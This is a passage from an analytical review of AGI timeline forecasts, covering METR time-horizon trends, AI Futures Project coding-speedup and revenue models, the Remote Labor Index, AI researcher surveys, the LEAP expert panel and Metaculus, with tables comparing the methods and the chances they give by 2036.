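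The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a pseudonymous analyst reran the calculation with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A consistent error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but with a four-month doubling time, that would shift a forecast by less than five months.

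Each doubling may not be an equally hard step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted across that easier range may exaggerate how fast the underlying ability was growing.

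### How long a task is long enough?

The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach various levels, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. A work-month is 167 hours and a work-year is 2,000. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doublings that get faster |
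|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
| One work-year | 2030 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Ten work-years | 2032 | 2029 | 2028 |
| No limit | Never | Never | 2029 |

The last row is the reason people argue about whether growth is faster than exponential. If AGI must be able to finish projects of any length that people can, steady doubling never gets there. In the last column, the doubling times add up to 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in mid-2029. One reason to expect this pattern is that a two-year project may need hardly any skills that a one-year project doesn't. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. The faster growth since 2024 could be the start of such a curve or just a steeper exponential, and we can't tell which from tasks of 16 hours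 or less.

The required horizon is no easier to determine. The AI Futures Project used time horizons to forecast its Automated Coder, but says it is unclear which horizon that milestone corresponds to, or whether any finite one does. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that in April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

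The horizon also depends on the success rate and the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. AGI in Davidson's sense must be able to do virtually all of these tasks, so its date depends on the kinds of work AI is slowest to master, and a trend in software tasks is a poor guide to those.

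### Forecasting from how much AI speeds up programmers

Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project now prefers its newer method based on the *coding speedup*, the factor by which AI makes programmers at leading AI companies faster. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) start with a simple version of this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. A speedup of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially.

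Kokotajlo estimated a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The speedup minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months needed | Automated Coder arrives |
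|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present speedup of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present speedup of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Required speedup of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The required level affects the forecast less here than it does with time horizons, which is one reason the AI Futures Project gives this method the most weight. The project's full model has a median requirement of 32, and raising Kokotajlo's requirement from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months.

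But the choice of 20 rests on an unstated assumption about the hardest tasks. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and humans still had to do the other 5%, programmers would be 20 times faster, but the company would still need them. A speedup of 20 corresponds to an Automated Coder only if AI is also close to being able to do the remaining tasks. The two forecasters in the example of 100 tasks disagreed about this long tail.

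The evidence for the present speedup is also weak. A METR study measured a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The surveys of Anthropic's staff show a rise from 1.25 to 4, which taken at face value gives a doubling time of two months. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the first is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. The second survey was also about an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

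People may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate the speedup minus one by the same factor, the starting point is wrong but the doubling time is unaffected. If their exaggeration has grown over time, the doubling time is wrong too.

A controlled experiment avoids this problem. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The pilot compared two AIs on one task with a clear score, so it doesn't show how much either speeds up a researcher compared with having no AI. Time horizons don't show this either. METR (2026) notes that converting a time horizon into a speedup would require records of how long people spend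 writing prompts, waiting and checking the results.

### Forecasting from revenue

The AI Futures Project's other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. It relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much a company would be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, and calculate when revenue will reach that level.

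Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecast assumes that growth will slow to five to seven times a year. At six times a year, raising the required revenue tenfold delays the forecast date by 15 months. Revenue is easy to measure and shows that customers find AI useful. But it also depends on prices and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers, and neither has much to do with whether AI can replace programmers.

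### How the AI Futures dates have moved

These are the medians for the Automated Coder from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland:

| Forecast from | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, their colleague Brendan Halstead gave January 2029. The three mostly agreed about the earliest plausible date. Kokotajlo and Halstead gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance by June 2027. Their dates for a 90% chance were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. Since they had all seen the same trends, the forty-year gap reflects how likely each thinks the trends are to break down. All these forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

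Forecasts changed again in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers reduces the ratio to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

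Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the estimate is right, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Part of AI progress comes from extra computing power, which AI has not accelerated, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises her rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally report 12, but this is weak support because the calculation is consistent with almost any figure from four upwards.

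In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. They now forecast a later milestone, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but everyone in the group now expects it in 2027. Extending the trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September, and extending self-reported speedups gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February.

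They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This is close to Davidson's definition of AGI, but without his limit on cost. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. They had not worked out why outcomes differed so much from their August model's predictions.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can replace people, rather than how much it speeds up their work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

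This progress is less dramatic when measured by failures, since the best AI still fails on nearly six projects in ten. One can estimate when AI will succeed on most projects by assuming that its odds of success grow exponentially, which gives the same S-shaped curve that METR fits to its tasks. The odds of success rose from about 1 to 39 to 0.7 to 1 in 13 months, a factor of 27. At that rate, AI would succeed on 90% of projects in September 2027 and on 99% in June 2028.

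Anthropic's table also gives scores of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without Fable 5.2, the record would have been about 21%, and the same calculation would move the predicted date for reaching 90% from September 2027 to June 2028. A fit to two points also can't show whether the last projects will be as easy to complete as the first.

Even a score of 100% would not amount to AGI, because freelance projects come with written instructions and end with something a client can inspect. Much office work has no written instructions or finished product to inspect, and it depends on knowing a company's people and history.

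### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks have the same limitation. METR compares its human testers to new employees, who know little about the project, and it can score most tasks automatically. AI performed substantially worse when METR judged its work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

Companies also train their models on problems similar to METR's test tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, many of them cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises of a kind OpenAI openly targets. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon.

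In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam compared the benchmark trend with data from inside AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He estimates that the benchmark trend had reached an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by September, while the real horizon was about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own research work and about nine minutes for Google's. The benchmark figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

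A fixed gap would matter less than slower growth. If the time horizon on real work were 33 times shorter but also doubled every four months, it would be 20 months behind, and forecasters could add that to their dates. If it doubles more slowly, the delay keeps growing. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no AI could do, perhaps because the request is unclear or the necessary files are missing. If a fifth of all requests were like that, even a perfect AI could barely reach 80% on the shortest tasks. Four months of data from one company are also weak evidence of a trend.

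In a smaller test at Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. A forecaster who extrapolates that index therefore knows only that a competent employee corresponds to a score above the current record, and still has to decide how far above.

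### When three methods agree

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, speedups and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates, and became slightly more confident because the dates agreed.

The agreement deserves only a little weight. The same person chose the required level for every method, and someone who feels that the Automated Coder is about two years away will tend to think the levels that give that date are reasonable. The methods also share a forecast of how fast effective compute will grow, so an error in it would move all three dates together. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased, and that Lifland had seen the simple speedup model's results before he chose his own speedup inputs.

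Lifland and Halstead both made their forecasts later than the model's to allow for mistakes nobody had noticed. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60%. Lifland had made a similar adjustment in 2025, choosing 2030 when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked better, but by November he expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027.

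### How trend forecasts have done so far

*AI 2027* made dozens of dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared them with events and found that overall progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At a steady 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

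The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

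A steady pace is itself an assumption, because the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027 as AI takes over research. Being 75% on schedule before that acceleration is weak evidence about whether it will happen. METR's Anthropic report is more direct evidence, and the AI Futures Project calculates from it that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario.

Extending the old trend would have underestimated progress in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 135 days in 2025. They would grow 3.3-fold in a year at the historical rate and 6.5-fold at the 2025 rate. He had also seen reasonable arguments for a much larger jump, to a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but this did not happen.

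FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* describes how the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario moved their dates later during 2025, when progress seemed a little slow, then about a year and a half earlier in April 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had helped with the original forecasts and was more sceptical, moved its own date from 2032 to 2031.

People have long expected the fast trend to slow. *METR Time Horizons* argued that this would happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, used so much of the total compute that it could no longer grow faster than that total. Instead, growth sped up in early 2026. In January, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had closed more than a third of the gap between five hours and her forecast,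 and by March she considered the forecast much too conservative.

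## What surveys and forecasting panels say

Few people who work on AI have built a model of when AGI will arrive, but many will give a date if asked. Surveys collect these dates, usually once. Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly and check their shorter-range predictions against what happened.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on two later rounds. In the summer of 2022, the survey received replies from 738 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. In October 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, the group widened its list to six conferences and journals and got 2,778 replies.

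Most respondents had a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is harder to achieve than AGI in Davidson's sense because it includes physical work. The others had a question about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them for it. These are the dates by which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

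| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI that can do every task barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one. Near-term expectations changed much less. Both recent surveys included the same 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry, and their dates moved only one year earlier on average. Respondents had mostly changed their minds about the long period after those milestones, for which they had the least evidence.

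The gap between the rows is harder to explain. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They may therefore have had the hardest work in mind, while people asked about "every task" may have had typical work in mind. If so, the gap comes from the long tail of hard tasks, which also divided the two forecasters in the example with 100 tasks.

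Katja Grace defends the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The group invited about 20,000 researchers individually, didn't mention risk in the invitation, and paid people to participate. About 15% took part, which is normal for a survey of this size. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This eases concerns about bias, since enthusiasts can't have dominated the results, but it also means that most of the dates are quick guesses by people whose expertise is in other subjects.

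AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and Grace said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. The 2023 answers predate the rapid growth in time horizons since 2024, so they are now useful mainly as history.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly split its respondents into two halves. It gave one half a list of probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half a list of years and asked for the probabilities. The answers should have matched, but for high-level machine intelligence the 50% date was 17 years away among those given probabilities and 34 years away among those given years.

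*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the raw answers depend on how the question is asked. Among respondents asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years. Among those asked for the chance within 20 years, the median was 30%.

The two versions differ by more than the 13-year shift between the surveys. The shift still seems real, because both surveys used both versions and it was statistically significant within the first version alone. But the 2047 date is much less certain than it appears, because the two versions separately give 2040 and 2057.

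### What a fitted curve adds

Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. AI Impacts combined the answers by fitting a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's points and averaging the curves. Respondents never saw the curves, which may imply probabilities they don't believe.

Suppose someone gives high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. These were the median answers in 2023. Many curves pass through both points, and they disagree about everything later:

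| Curve | Years until the chance reaches 90% | Chance that it takes more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 52 | Under 1% |
| Log-uniform | 80 | 4% |
| Lognormal (a bell curve on a scale of factors of ten) | 80 | 7% |

The median answer for a 90% chance was 50 years, which favours the gamma here. But AI Impacts didn't ask about probabilities above 90%, so the far tail depends entirely on the choice of curve. If someone reserves the last 10% because AGI may be impossible, the gamma will still make AGI nearly certain within a century.

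A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. But when he used flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed, because the individual errors mostly canceled out.

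Even without a curve, the three median answers imply that the hazard rate, the annual chance of success if it hasn't happened yet, will rise, as it does when a field works through a limited range of difficulty. If the chance of success is 10% in the first five years and the hazard rate never rises, the chance within 20 years can't exceed 34%, but the median answer was 50%. So these answers don't fit a Pareto distribution over years. They also don't fit a Pareto distribution over effort that grows at a steady percentage rate, because that gives a constant hazard rate.

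The forecast depends more on how respondents' answers are combined than on how a curve is fitted to each person's answers. Averaging the years doesn't give a useful forecast, since the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 780,000 years, while the median was 70. AI Impacts instead averaged the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski used the median probability, though he had very little confidence that this was better, and pooled the questions about tasks and occupations. His method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore produce a headline date of 2047 or 2073, and he would prefer that people quote a range. He also found that the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and a single combined curve can't show that disagreement.

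### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, began a monthly panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

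The panel's AGI forecasts come from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
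- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

Davidson's definition is stricter about cost and coverage, and the panel's is stricter about quality. The panel also requires that the system be for sale, so if a company built AGI and kept it for its own use, or a government blocked its release, the date would be later than Davidson's. (A footnote in the institute's post gives a different wording, in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

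| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Median date, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |

The experts' median date for AGI is 2050 if it arrives this century, which they considered 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40%. On the same condition, they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which become 20% and 60% overall. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two questions, which may have come from different experts.

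The range from 2039 to 2065 describes a typical expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation across the panel's early forecasts to this kind of individual uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. If AGI dates follow the same pattern, the full spread of expert opinion is considerably wider than those 26 years.

The last row of the table helps explain why the panel's dates are so much later than those of trend forecasters. Experts expected AGI to arrive about 20 years after AI could reliably do eight-hour software tasks, and superforecasters expected a gap of 19 years. Someone who extrapolates time horizons might expect a gap of two or three years. The disagreement is mostly about how much remains to be done once AI is good at software tasks.

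Panellists have somewhat raised their forecasts of AI's impact. The institute twice asked them to rate its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Over nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three quarters of panellists changed their answer by no more than one level.

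A later round, in May and June 2026, covered risks and produced no new date for AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The panel counts only systems that people can buy, so such restrictions could delay AGI under its definition without slowing research.

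### A share mistaken for a probability

One of the panel's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would be closest to this scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (Yarrow Bouchard, 2025). The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance of happening.

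titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two numbers differ. Take someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The calculation can also convert a predicted share into a probability. If she had predicted a share of 23%, the probability she gave to rapid progress would have been only about 4%. Nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from their predicted shares without knowing how much each expert trusts the rest of the panel.

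In December 2025 the institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the predicted share of panellists. It defended asking the question this way because it can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, even though people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. It also said that the mistake did not affect the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that the criticism concerns only one question out of 18. But the answers to that question remain hard to interpret, because at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it and others probably did too.

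The correction doesn't address Bouchard's separate objection that no option describes less progress than the slow scenario, in which AI does about half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

For the 2026 question about AGI, experts estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which avoids the main error. But their answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, followed by ten years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050. Such a delay is easy to imagine, given how much people already disagree about today's systems.

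### Metaculus and the effect of who answers

Metaculus lets anyone forecast and combines the answers, giving more weight to recent ones. Its main question on general AI is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" To count, a system must pass tests that include a long, adversarial Turing test and assembling a model car with a robot. It needn't be able to do every job, and its cost needn't match a human's pay. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. By mid-2026 it was November 2030, about 17 years before the superforecasters' date.

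Definitions account for some of that difference, but so does the choice of people. According to Epoch AI, the AI Digest recruited 421 people for a survey about AI progress in 2025, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as AI Impacts did. Half of the respondents expected it by 2030, compared with 2047 for the researchers surveyed in 2023. Little more than a year separates the surveys, so most of the 17-year difference probably comes from who chose to answer. People who volunteer for a survey about fast AI progress tend to expect it already. Three quarters of the AI Digest's respondents also gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

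### Why surveys don't confirm the models

A survey and a model that give similar dates are rarely two separate pieces of evidence, because the people surveyed have seen the same charts and read the same forecasts as everyone else. Many of the AI Digest's respondents said they had extended earlier trends. The survey also gave them current values to start from, and an out-of-date revenue figure probably lowered the forecasts. Metaculus users can see the site's combined forecast as well as published models. One person's date may combine a biological estimate, an extrapolated trend and a colleague's opinion, without that person knowing how much each contributed.

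In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years researchers gave when asked directly about every task, but far from the 93 years they gave for every occupation. Researchers may have extrapolated from their own experience when they thought about tasks, but not when they thought about occupations.

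Shared sources also limit what a large sample can achieve. If everyone's errors were independent, averaging thousands of answers would remove nearly all of them. Suppose instead that the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of 0.5. The typical error of an average of n people, as a fraction of one person's, is then

√(0.5 + 0.5/n).

Combining ten people's forecasts reduces the error by 26%, and combining 2,778 people's forecasts reduces it by 29%. Grace and colleagues similarly say that their confidence band was narrower in 2023 because more people had answered, not because respondents agreed more.

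Surveys contain information that the models leave out. A researcher may know that a method has stopped working, or that a problem everyone worries about is nearly solved, long before this appears in any trend. But if a survey reports only dates, readers can't separate this knowledge from whatever else shaped the answers, so the written explanations that the expert panel collects are worth reading.

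### How accurate forecasters have been

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. Experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. The experts' predictions also looked just like earlier ones that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

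The panel's dates fit the old pattern of predicting general AI in about 20 years. In 2026, the experts' conditional median was 24 years away and the superforecasters' was 21. They could still be right, since a 20-year forecast repeated every decade will eventually come true. But the pattern suggests that people may say "about 20 years" when they think something is possible but can't see how it will happen. The Metaculus forecast, at about four years, departs from this pattern.

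Nobody can check forecasts of AGI yet, but experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress in shorter-term forecasts. In a late-2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so the score is weaker evidence of a jump than it looks. But earlier work by the institute had found the same bias on three other benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

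Forecasters surveyed in the spring of 2026 again appear to have underestimated AI progress. Experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. By September, on Naam's estimate of the benchmark trend, the figure was above 26 hours. If that is roughly right, AI passed the eight-hour mark about four years before the experts' median date.

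The AI Digest's respondents, who expected AGI much sooner, did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest jointly compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
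| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on mathematics and machine learning, too low on hacking and computer use, and slightly too high on software. They were much less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they were among the most enthusiastic forecasters, and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", and OpenAI did raise it.

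We can't use these scores to judge whose AGI dates to trust. Among the AI Digest's respondents, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Their predictions were slightly less accurate than those of respondents who expected it later, but the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree by decades about AGI, if only one of them thinks the benchmarks measure progress towards it.

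The repeated underestimates are still a reason to move the expert panel's dates earlier, though by an unknown amount. If AI reached eight-hour software tasks four years ahead of the experts' forecast, and they were right that AGI would follow 20 years later, their conditional median for AGI would move from 2050 to 2046. If they misjudged those 20 years as badly as they misjudged the benchmarks, the median would be much earlier. No forecast scored so far tests their 20-year estimate.

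## How the methods compare and how to combine them

Forecasts of general AI range from under a 3% chance by 2036 to roughly even odds before 2028. They differ partly because their methods use different evidence and partly because they predict different events.

| Method | Main assumption | Evidence used | Evidence left out | Milestone | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto prior with α = 1 (2026) | Nobody knows the scale of the problem | 70 years of failure | Growth in effort, progress in AI | AGI | 50% by 2096 |
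| Semi-informative priors (2021) | AGI resembles other ambitious research goals | Past projects, growth in inputs, failure up to 2020 | Progress in AI | AGI | 8% by 2036 |
| Biological anchors (2020) | Enough training compute produces transformative AI | Brains, evolution, compute prices, spending, algorithms | Most of what AI can do | Transformative AI | 50% by 2052 |
| Compute needed for each task (2023) | Harder tasks need more compute, and automation speeds up research | The biological anchors, guesses about the gap between easy and hard tasks | Later measurements of AI ability | AGI | 50% by 2043 |
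| Trend extrapolation (August 2026) | Trends continue up to a level the forecaster chooses | Time horizons, coding speedups, revenue | Obstacles that no current measure detects | Automated Coder | 50% by November 2027 to January 2030 |
| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Researchers' judgements are informative | Whatever respondents knew | Events after October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
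| Expert panel (2026) | Panellists can judge both AI and one another | Whatever panellists knew | Events after early May 2026 | AGI that is on sale and that most of the panel recognises | 40% by 2050 |

### The chance by the end of 2036

Davidson made his forecasts for the end of 2036, and several others contain enough detail to give a figure for the same date.

| Forecast | Milestone | Chance by the end of 2036 |
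|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors, calendar years only, no AGI by 2026 | AGI | 2.6% |
| Semi-informative priors, all measures of effort, no AGI by 2025 | AGI | 4.6% |
| Pareto prior with α = 1, no AGI by 2026 | AGI | 12.5% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI on sale and recognised by the panel | Under 20% |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 20% |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Between 20% and 50% |
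| Metaculus, mid-2026 | "General" AI that passes a set of tests | Over 50% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to do all white-collar work | At least 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 76% |

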